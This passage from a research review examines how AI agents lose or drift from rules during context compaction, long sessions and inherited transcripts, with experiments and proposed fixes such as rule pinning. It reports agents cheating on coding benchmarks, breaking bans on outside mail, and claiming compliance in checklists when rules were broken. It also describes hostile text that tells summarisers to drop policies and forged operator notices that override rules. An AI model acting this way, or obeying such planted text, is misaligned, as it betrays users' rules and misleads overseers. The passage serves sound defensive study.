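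Chen then had three models work from one another's summaries to test whether the fault lay with the model that wrote the summary or the model that acted on it. This test used the five tasks with organisational rules, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

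GLM's good record came from its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's, it broke the rule in 53% of episodes. Chen also tested removing the rule from a summary. GLM's violation rate rose to 60%, then fell to zero when the rule was restored. The paper concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, which is a little too strong. The summariser largely determines whether the agent receives the rule, but agents behave differently without it. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

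GLM's summaries are not always reliable either. With LangMem's summarising component, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The main experiment used a tight limit, so a harness that allows longer summaries would probably score better than 30% after one compaction. But long sessions are compacted several times, and violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. After it compacts, Codex warns users that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate, in a message quoted by Tirmazi and colleagues.

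### Which rules are most at risk

Compaction did the most damage to an organisation's own rules. For five such rules, including a spending limit and a language policy, violations rose by 50 percentage points on average. For the rule against sending mail outside the firm, they rose by 62. For four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, they rose by only 6. Models are trained not to disclose such numbers, so they usually refuse with or without a reminder, but they are not trained to follow one firm's ban on outside mail. Safety tests that use only well-known norms will therefore miss most of the problem.

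Where a rule is stored matters just as much. Chen gave three models the same policies through different channels. Violations didn't rise when the policy was in the system message, which the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a recalled memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Santos-Grueiro found the same division by replaying recorded agent runs in increasingly tight space. Rules in protected positions always reached the model. The harnesses dropped or weakened rules stored as ordinary history, or kept them only by exceeding the space allowed.

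### Hostile content that makes the loss more likely

Anyone whose text the agent reads can influence what the summary leaves out. Very long documents trigger compaction sooner and leave less room for the rule in the summary. More directly, an attacker can address the summarising model and give it a reason to omit standing policies. Unlike poisoning through compaction, this attack only has to remove a true sentence, so a filter that checks the finished summary for suspicious content would find nothing.

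Neither attack raised the average violation rate in the main experiment. The rate was 26% with bulky documents and 28% with a fixed instruction to the summariser, compared with 30% with no attacker. But the rate did rise for some models that had few or no violations after ordinary compaction. GLM-5.1 went from 0% to 22% with the fixed instruction, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 4% to 19% with the bulky documents.

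Chen also tried several wordings of the instruction on three models and kept the most effective one for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ignored the fixed instruction, then broke the rule in 65% of episodes. The abstract of *Governance Decay* reports a rise from 0% to 65%, but the fairer baseline is 40%, the rate at which the model broke the rule when given a bulky hostile document with no instruction in it. The 65% is also somewhat inflated because Chen chose the wording after seeing the results.

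### Good scores with missing rules

These results seem to conflict with everyday experience, since coding agents regularly compact their contexts and still finish long projects. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, testing frontier models on hours-long tasks such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They kept the harness fixed and changed only the number of tokens that triggers compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000.

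The scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run and did as well as it did with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also has a million-token window, compacted too rarely to tell whether compaction affected its scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on the paper-replication tasks at the higher settings but 0.38 at the lowest.

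The program-rebuilding tasks also came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The first summary of a run dropped an average of 0.92 of these rules. The average loss rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth, although the compaction prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Part of this rise probably comes from a change in which models were still compacting. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the others and dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

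Both findings can be true because the score measures the program, and the agent can recover most of what it needs to write that program. After a compaction, it can reread its code, notes and test results from disk, but the rules are only in the first message. An agent that has lost the rules can still write a program that passes every test, and copying the original would help it do so.

Salle and colleagues therefore rescored the runs and gave zero to any that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average however many compactions a run had. The stricter scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also longer, so the agent has more time to cheat.

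They found no clear direct effect of losing a rule. They counted each rule after each compaction as one case. Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) where the summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, but in 10 of them it started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have been the cause in those runs. Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 trials designed to check whether missing rules change behaviour.

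The 0.6% rate and the inbox experiment's 37% differ mostly because the studies counted different things. In the inbox sessions the agent constantly had occasion to delete something, and in ConstraintRot it is asked outright to take the forbidden action. In the program-rebuilding runs, the agent had little reason to break any particular rule during most stretches between compactions. The office assistant is somewhere in between, since it might go a week without having to write to an outsider and then be asked to inform everyone involved.

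Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. Users had stated 269 constraints, and the next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in ConPACT. However, about a third of these constraints described what to build, and summaries dropped only 6% of those. They dropped 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent may do or change. These two groups are the closest to ConPACT's side constraints, so a loss of roughly one in three is probably a better estimate for the rule about outside mail in such products than either overall figure. The agent violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of the 137 kept constraints that did. This difference could be due to chance.

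### Pinning a rule

If the harness can identify the rule, it can keep an exact copy outside the text to be summarised and reinsert it after every compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It reduced violations to 0% for all seven models, even with the bulky documents and the fixed instruction to the summariser. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, under 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

A pinned rule might make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as sending mail to an internal address. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was in its original place in the full context.

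Pinning sometimes failed when an attacker could pose as someone with the right to change the rule. When a forged operator notice in the recent context declared the pinned policies out of date, agents violated them in 17% of episodes. Adding a statement to the pin that nothing in the conversation could override it reduced this to 10%. Since the model has no certain way to tell which text is genuine, Chen concludes that real changes to a rule must reach the harness from outside the context.

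The 0% is also better than the inbox experiment would suggest, since restating the rule there still left deletions in 13% of sessions. This could be because ConstraintRot ends with a single tool call soon after the rule reappears, while the inbox agent kept working through the remaining mail and the restated rule became one more old message. A fair test of pinning would have to run as long as the inbox experiment did.

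A simpler safeguard is to check, before each call to the model, that all the current rules fit in the context, and to stop if they don't. Santos-Grueiro proposes repeating the rules exactly and running this check as the baseline that any more elaborate design should have to beat.

### Finding the rules to pin

ConstraintRot gives the agent one clearly stated policy per scenario. The employee's rule might instead be half a sentence in a request about something else, so the harness has to recognise it before it can preserve it. Wang and colleagues use a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find such rules, without extra training. After each user message, the model receives that message, the assistant's previous reply and the list of rules found so far. It adds to the list any instruction that would still apply if the user changed the subject several turns later. The harness attaches the list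 to every summary.

The extractor caught 90% of the constraints in chat, 94% in tool use and 95% in research. Compliance on ConPACT's multiple-choice questions rose from about 54% to 93–96%, within about two points of the agent's score when the testers supplied the rule themselves. The extra processing took 0.03 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history with one user message and about 13 seconds with 257.

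It did worst on limits to what the agent may do, and losing these is likely to do the most harm. It caught 88% of them on average and 83% in chat, so in a long chat it would miss about one in six. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy the agent had loaded from memory or a document. As described, it only adds to its list. If the employee lifted the ban on outside mail at noon, the list would still contain the ban at four, possibly beside a later entry that contradicts it.

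Reading only the user's messages has a security advantage, because the supplier's mail can't add a rule directly. It could still add one through the assistant's previous reply, if that reply quotes the mail. Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting the rules from the user's messages before any untrusted material enters the context. After compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains each rule. If one is missing, ordinary code either blocks the summary or repairs it. They warn that hostile text can also target the checking model.

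Another option is to rewrite less of the context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of coding agents in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many problems as summarising did, at lower cost. But as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in that study kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost a rule stated there. In a session as long as the assistant's working day, the text not replaced by placeholders would eventually fill the context window.

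A hook in the harness would still enforce the rule about outside mail if the summary and the extractor had both lost it. It is harder to write code that enforces a request to see any mail that might sound like a commitment before it goes out. The agent will follow that request only if the wording is still in its context.

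## Drift from the original goal over many turns

An agent can also stray from its task even when the original request is still in its context word for word. After forty small follow-up questions, for example, the office assistant was drafting arguments for a lower price and had left the delivery dates out of its summary. Researchers call this drift, but they use the word for at least three different things.

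### Three meanings of drift

Drift can mean losing information from the conversation, for instance because a summary omitted it or the model overlooks it. It can also mean departing from instructions, as when the employee asked for three bullet points and the ninth version has seven, or departing from an assigned goal. An assistant that works towards a lower price instead of finding out the dates has departed from its goal, even if it still writes three bullet points.

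Asking the agent to repeat its instructions helps separate lost information from the other two. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each. Over six turns, a scripted user pressed the models to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints. The last of these restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of final proposals that did not fully meet at least one constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

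Most of those failures stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. A stricter judge gave higher failure rates for every model. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the failures.

A user may also change the goal, and the agent should then follow the new one. If the employee writes at noon that the dates no longer matter and the firm needs a better price, an assistant that keeps reporting dates has failed. A tester measuring drift therefore needs a record of which goal applied at each step. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators still have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. In the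 office example, the arguments about price are legitimate if one of the forty questions asked for them, but the assistant should still have included the dates because nobody withdrew that request.

### Drift as distance from another model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure drift as the distance between two models that receive the same conversation. The test model gives each possible next token a probability. So does a reference model, GPT-4.1, which stands in for behaviour consistent with the goal. With $q_t$ for the test model's probabilities at turn $t$ and $p_t$ for the reference model's, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

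$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t) = \sum_y q_t(y) \ln \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

For each token $y$, the formula takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to it. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios, weighting each by the token's probability under the test model. The result is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

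Suppose the next word of the assistant's reply is either "dates" or "price". The reference model gives these words 90% and 10%, and the test model gives each 50%. Then

$$D = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

If the reference model had given "price" a probability of only 1%, the divergence would be about 1.61, because the test model would often produce a word that is very unlikely under the reference model.

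Dongre and colleagues measured this drift in two experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In the first, the models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed constraints (three bullet points, academic tone, a word limit) while the user asked for a more conversational style, then an anecdote, and so on. In the second, the models simulated customers for about ten turns in τ-bench, a simulation of shop and airline service. The second experiment therefore shows how far a simulated customer strays from its assigned goal, and an agent may stray by a different amount.

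In both experiments the divergence went up and down without growing steadily. Dongre and colleagues describe this with a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic tendency of the divergence to rise or fall from its current level, $\eta_t$ is random variation of at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a corrective step such as a reminder of the goal. The equilibrium $D^*$ is the level at which the expected change is zero. If the divergence tends to fall when above $D^*$ and rise when below it, it will stay near $D^*$ however long the conversation lasts.

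Dongre and colleagues estimated the equilibrium by fitting a straight line to the changes, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and taking the point where the line crosses zero, $-a/b$. For Llama-3.1-8B this gave $29.2/1.43 \approx 20.4$. When the user restated the original constraints at two points in the run, the estimate fell to 17.6. Among the simulated customers, reminders lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised a judge model's scores by 16 to 27%. The researchers conclude that drift is a controllable equilibrium and that decay isn't inevitable.

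### Problems with the equilibrium argument

Eight turns give only seven turn-to-turn changes. Each line was probably fitted to seven points, since the published rank correlations all take values that seven points can produce. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. A level that stays stable for eight turns with such models is little evidence about an agent that makes several hundred calls.

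The choice of reference is another difficulty. A constant difference in style between two models raises $D_t$ even if neither drifts, and $D_t$ stays flat if both drift by giving in to the user's requests at the same pace. Dongre and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 diverges from itself by less than 0.05, but their table lists its estimated equilibrium as 1.8.

The fitted lines don't show that anything pulls the divergence back. After rolling a six, a player will usually roll something lower, although nothing pulls the die down. The same holds for any series of independent readings with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the next change and the current reading is $-\sigma^2$, so the fitted line has

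$$b = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1, \qquad a = \mu, \qquad -\frac{a}{b} = \mu$$

and explains half of the variance in the changes. Pure noise therefore produces a negative slope and an "equilibrium" equal to the average reading. The published slopes without reminders are −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, and both lines explain 49% of the variance, which is almost exactly what noise would give. Such noise is also bounded, so these results are compatible with the claim that drift levels off. But without evidence of a restoring force there is less reason to expect the level to hold beyond the eighth turn.

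The estimate of 17.6 has a slope of −2.44, so each turn would multiply the distance from the equilibrium by $1 - 2.44 = -1.44$. A small deviation would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the divergence would never settle at 17.6. For Llama-3.1-70B, reminders raised the estimated equilibrium from 14.8 to 15.7. The judge's scores are better evidence that reminders help.

Dongre and colleagues also state a bound on the distance from equilibrium. Let $d_t$ be that distance at turn $t$, $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1, and $\bar\delta$ the average strength of the reminders. Then

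$$d_t \le \lambda^t d_0 + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1 - \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$, $\bar\delta = 2$ and a starting distance of 4, the right-hand side of the bound is 0 after one turn and −1 after two. A distance can't be negative, so the bound fails whenever reminders are stronger than the noise, which is the case it is meant to explain. The paper calls the bound illustrative, and it can be repaired. In the linear case, steady reminders would lower the equilibrium by $\bar\delta/(1-\lambda)$, and the divergence would stay within $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ of the new level despite the noise. Even weak reminders would then help a little.

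### When reminders help

A reminder should help an agent that has lost track of its instructions more than one that can still recite them. Kruthof tested this by having the models review the brief after the second and fourth turns. The share of non-compliant proposals fell by about 19 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, to 36.0%, and by about 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 86.8%. It hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B (93.4% to 92.1%) or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Proposals also remained as overcomplicated as before.

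The models' final messages usually included a checklist of constraints, but the checklists never flagged any that the judge found stretched or broken. An employee who asks the assistant "are you still following my instructions?" will probably get a yes even if it isn't. Comparing the draft with the instructions takes longer but is much more informative.

Reminders at fixed turns can also come too late or at the wrong moment. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a second agent that monitors the run and is trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to step in. This is difficult, according to the paper, because drift builds up from actions that each look plausible at the time.

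### The stock-trading test

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulation that later work on goal drift uses. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional investment fund. Its system prompt sets one goal, such as maximising profit. The emails and news articles it receives contain arguments for a competing goal, such as reducing carbon emissions, but no direct instruction to switch. Each step is one quarter of trading. The available stocks serve either one goal or the other, so the score depends on what the agent buys rather than on what it says about its aims.

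All four models in the study, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. In a harder version of the test, the agent had to pursue the other goal first and switch back to its original goal once the fund reached a target. The longer the first phase, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps, even when no one emailed it to argue against its goal.

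To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents drift more because they imitate the behaviour in their own history than because they are far from the system prompt. Most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

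Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a new score. Let $B_{\text{sys}}$ be the money invested at step $t$ in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{mis}}$ the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and $B$ the total budget. Then

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{sys}} - B_{\text{mis}}}{B}\right)$$

A portfolio entirely in the right stocks scores 0, and one entirely in the wrong stocks scores 1. An agent with \$8 million of its \$10 million in the right stocks and \$2 million in the wrong ones scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. Uninvested money counts half as much as money in the wrong stocks, so an agent that puts \$5 million in the right stocks and leaves the rest uninvested scores 0.25. The score measures the portfolio at one moment, so an agent can return to 0 after correcting a mistake. The original score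 added up investments over the whole run, so early mistakes still counted at the end.

Under direct pressure for 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while drift in all the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations. This result alone would suggest that better models had solved goal drift.

### Taking over a run that has already drifted

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a 30-step transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps under the same pressure and system prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, moved further from the goal. In a second version, the transcript included a switch between two goals.

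| Model | Continues a drifted run | Continues after a 32-step first phase | Adopts a reversed goal | Puts the system prompt's goal above the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Recovers | Yes | In every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Not consistently | Yes | In every run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Names the right goal, recovers partly | Not consistently | Mostly | More often than without thinking |
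| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts | Not consistently | No | Third best |

Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in both versions. Several other models stated the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. The wording of the system prompt may partly explain this. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence saying that the budget included existing investments, and without it GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully.

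The first version of the test relies on a single GPT-4o-mini transcript, so another transcript might change which models fail. The effect itself is better supported, because other work finds it in quite different tasks. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had one model continue another's conversation about a text passage. The answers shifted even though the passage was still in the context, which suggests that the new model relied on the earlier answers.

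In practice, models often receive a history they didn't write. This happens when the office assistant's vendor upgrades the model partway through a task, or when the harness passes easy steps to a cheaper model. A tester can imitate this by running one task twice with the same instructions, once from a clean history and once from a transcript in which another agent has drifted from the goal.

### Reversed goals, an emergency room and ranks

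The last two columns of the table come from tests without an inherited transcript. In the goal-reversal test, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept maximising profit. Keeping an old goal when it should change is the opposite of ordinary drift, but the cause may be the same, since the agent may be imitating the 15 steps of buying for profit in its history. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) found a milder form in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the rule changed to favour a new group of tools, both models used that group but added others to it.

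The final column shows whether a model gives the system prompt priority over a user message that names the opposite goal. This is only weakly linked to resisting drift. Qwen3-235B ranked third at keeping the system prompt's goal but was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models rarely kept the system prompt's goal but switched reliably when the prompt itself changed. In an office, a plain request from the user might well be a legitimate change of goal, so a low score in this column isn't always a fault.

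Menon and colleagues also built an emergency-room simulation. The agent orders a queue of patients and has to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and complaints push it to go by medical need. Drift is the share of insured-uninsured pairs that are in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients form four such pairs, so a queue ordered uninsured, insured, insured, uninsured scores $2/4 = 0.5$. Most of the newer models held to the goal here too, and they recovered from inherited drift much better than in stock trading. After a drifted run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. This may be because the task is simpler, with a queue to sort and no old purchases to sell.

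Few people would want an agent to hold to that goal, and a model that puts a dying patient first may be acting on values from its training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Coding agents worked through 12 requests under a rule in a project file, while the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that favoured speed over security checks, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly ever broke the rule. A drift test that pushes in only one direction can therefore make a model look stable or unstable when it is acting on its preferences.

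### Models released since mid-2026

Nobody appears to have published the inherited-transcript test on GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, but three studies cover parts of the question.

*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has agents build browser games over several hours, with around a thousand model calls and several compactions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked on the requested game throughout. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its own initial plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but nearly all of the unplanned work served the goal, and someone had typically approved it after the agent wrote the plan. A test that compared the work only with the first plan would have counted that work as drift. However, the agents had no competing goal to resist, and the half-built game on disk was a constant reminder of the task.

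Instructions about how to work fared worse in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a study of research projects lasting several days. The agents acknowledged rules early in the run and later ignored them. In a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness put nearly all the instructions in a file that the agent read on every turn. The same failures still appeared, so lost information can't easily explain them.

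In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how open models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, perform when they inherit another model's history. They switched models between sessions of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks in which later tasks depended on earlier ones. When DeepSeek took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it completed 38.6% of the remaining tasks with the raw history and 43.8% with a summary instead. Both scores were lower than its score with its own history. Models copied their predecessors' habits, such as how they worded searches and whether they checked their results. Performance also shifted when the inherited history and the model's own had the same record of successes and failures, so earlier mistakes don't explain the whole effect.

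Summarising can delete a user's rule, but here it removed some of the weaker model's bad habits, along with good ones. When Qwen3.5-4B took over from DeepSeek, it completed 28.2% of the remaining tasks with the raw history and 16.9% with a summary.

The earlier pattern seems to hold in part. The newest models keep to a goal over long runs when nothing opposes it, but inherited histories still influence at least the open ones. Choi and colleagues left out the closed models because the providers don't reveal the raw reasoning the study needed, so we don't know whether GPT-5.1's resistance carried over to its successors.

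### Does drift level off or compound?

Several results suggest that drift is bounded. *AMEL* (2026) gave models a run of earlier judgments, 90% of them "yes" or 90% "no", and measured how far this biased the next judgment. The bias was about the same after 50 turns as after 5. In Kruthof's turn-by-turn scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of non-compliant proposals jumped from 42.1% to 78.9% at the second turn and reached only 86.8% by the fifth. Although non-compliance levelled off, the proposals in the same conversations kept getting more complicated.

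The argument that drift compounds depends on agents reacting to their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more errors when the context contains their earlier errors. Larger models were no better in this respect, but models that reason before answering were. Saebo and colleagues saw rule violations rise with the number of requests, mostly under pressure. But each new request also added comments arguing against the rule, so the rise could be due to the accumulated arguments as much as to the agent's own earlier behavior.

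Even if an agent's risk of failure per turn stays constant, the chance that it has failed at least once grows with every turn. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested interactive storytelling, and only 42% of GPT-5.2's runs lasted 20 turns without a fatal contradiction. A fixed risk of 4.2% per turn would produce that figure, since $0.958^{20} \approx 0.42$, and would leave about 1% of runs intact after 100 turns. If the office assistant has a steady 4% chance per turn of dropping the delivery dates, and nobody puts them back, most long conversations will end without them.

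Averages can also hide a few disastrous runs. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs where it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to a full context window. The average over all runs could stay steady while collapses became more common, as long as the other runs improved.

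The bounded view fits short conversations in which the user's requests stay much the same, but it fits less well once an agent's departures from its goal leave traces that it later treats as precedent, such as purchases, notes or its own earlier replies. GPT-4o mini drifted after a first phase without any hostile emails, which indicates that such a history can be enough to cause drift. A more direct test would let an agent drift under pressure, then remove the pressure and continue for the same number of steps. If a restoring force exists, the agent should return to its goal without help.

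## Overload from long contexts and long tasks

The office assistant follows the rule about outside mail when its context holds five emails but breaks it when the context holds four hundred. Comparing only these two inboxes can't show what causes this context rot, because the inboxes differ in several ways.

### Four kinds of load

The larger inbox has more tokens and also more dates and addresses that look like the right ones. The message the assistant needs may be anywhere in it. The task may also take more steps that depend on one another, such as finding the contract, then its owner, then the owner's deputy, then the deputy's address.

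| Load | What the tester changes | What the tester holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Adds meaningless filler before the needed mail | The task, and the distance between the mail and the question |
| Distracting items | Replaces neutral filler with mails that resemble the needed one | Total length, position and task |
| Position | Moves the needed mail to the start, middle or end | All the text |
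| Dependent steps | Lengthens the chain of lookups | Total length, by padding the shorter chains |

The test in the last row is the hardest to run with an agent, because every step adds a tool call and its result to the context. The number of tokens therefore rises with the number of steps unless the tester pads the short tasks.

### Finding a fact in a million tokens

Early work focused on where a fact appears in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that models used a fact well when it was at the start or end of a long input, but often missed one in the middle. Later results are less consistent. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) varied whether the code needed to answer a question was at the start, middle or end of the context. Most of the open models it tested favoured text near the end, particularly when the code was in COBOL, an old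 programming language.

The usual retrieval test for current models is the 8-needle version of MRCR v2. It hides eight nearly identical requests and their replies in a long conversation, then asks for one particular reply, so models must handle distracting items as well as length. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported a score of 16.4% at a million tokens for a Gemini model. By spring 2026, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, scores at that length ranged from 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On inputs half as long, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against directly comparing scores from different sources, but the GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra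 scores come from the same source.

Retrieval of this kind is therefore close to solved for at least one model, but tasks that require reasoning over the whole input still get harder as the input grows. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of connections between points and has to trace paths through them. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5's score falls from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 85.9 to 68.1. A longer list also describes a larger network, which may cause this drop as much as the extra tokens do.

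### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models do worse on long inputs even when they can find everything they need. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between them. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming problems. To measure retrieval, they separately asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

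When essay filler brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler. But its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

An essay might distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces. Accuracy improved but did not fully recover. With 30,000 spaces, both Llama and Mistral-7B lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the sums. The spaces also separated the evidence from the question, so in another version they put the spaces before the evidence, which kept it next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

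They also put filler back in the gap but masked it, so the model could not attend to it. The table gives accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

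Masking removes all distraction. The model attends to exactly the same text as in the short version, and only the distance between the evidence and the question changes. Putting spaces in front of the evidence holds that distance fixed, but the model still attends to the spaces. Neither condition isolates length completely, so the claim in the paper's title depends on combining the two. Du and colleagues connect the decline to training, in which models see some positions much more often than others.

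The closed models of the time handled the spaces better. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score on the sums did not drop, but it lost 7.0 points in mathematics and 1.0 on multiple choice. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple choice, but random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model probably wasn't answering in the expected format.

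*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points at the longer length, though one model showed no loss. This study is more recent and covers more models than the earlier evidence, but it is less controlled because the added text was real documents, which can distract a model as well as lengthen the context.

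Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essay as filler, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, since the score also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without any filler. For GPT-4o, on questions whose answers might be spread over several documents, the gain was 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens, 4.0 at 32,000 and 2.2 at 128,000. If the method fixed the problems caused by length, the gain would probably keep growing as the context got longer.

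An office assistant could do the same by copying the supplier's three messages into a fresh context before writing its summary. It would also have to copy the rule about outside mail, or the rule would be lost, just as it is in a bad compaction.

### Counting dependent steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes the decline to the number of steps. The study tested nine models on four artificial tasks in 10,664 runs. In three tasks, the model received a series of operations and had to update account balances, follow a variable through reassignments, or edit a short string. In the fourth, ToolQA, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling an inspection tool that revealed only the next link each time.

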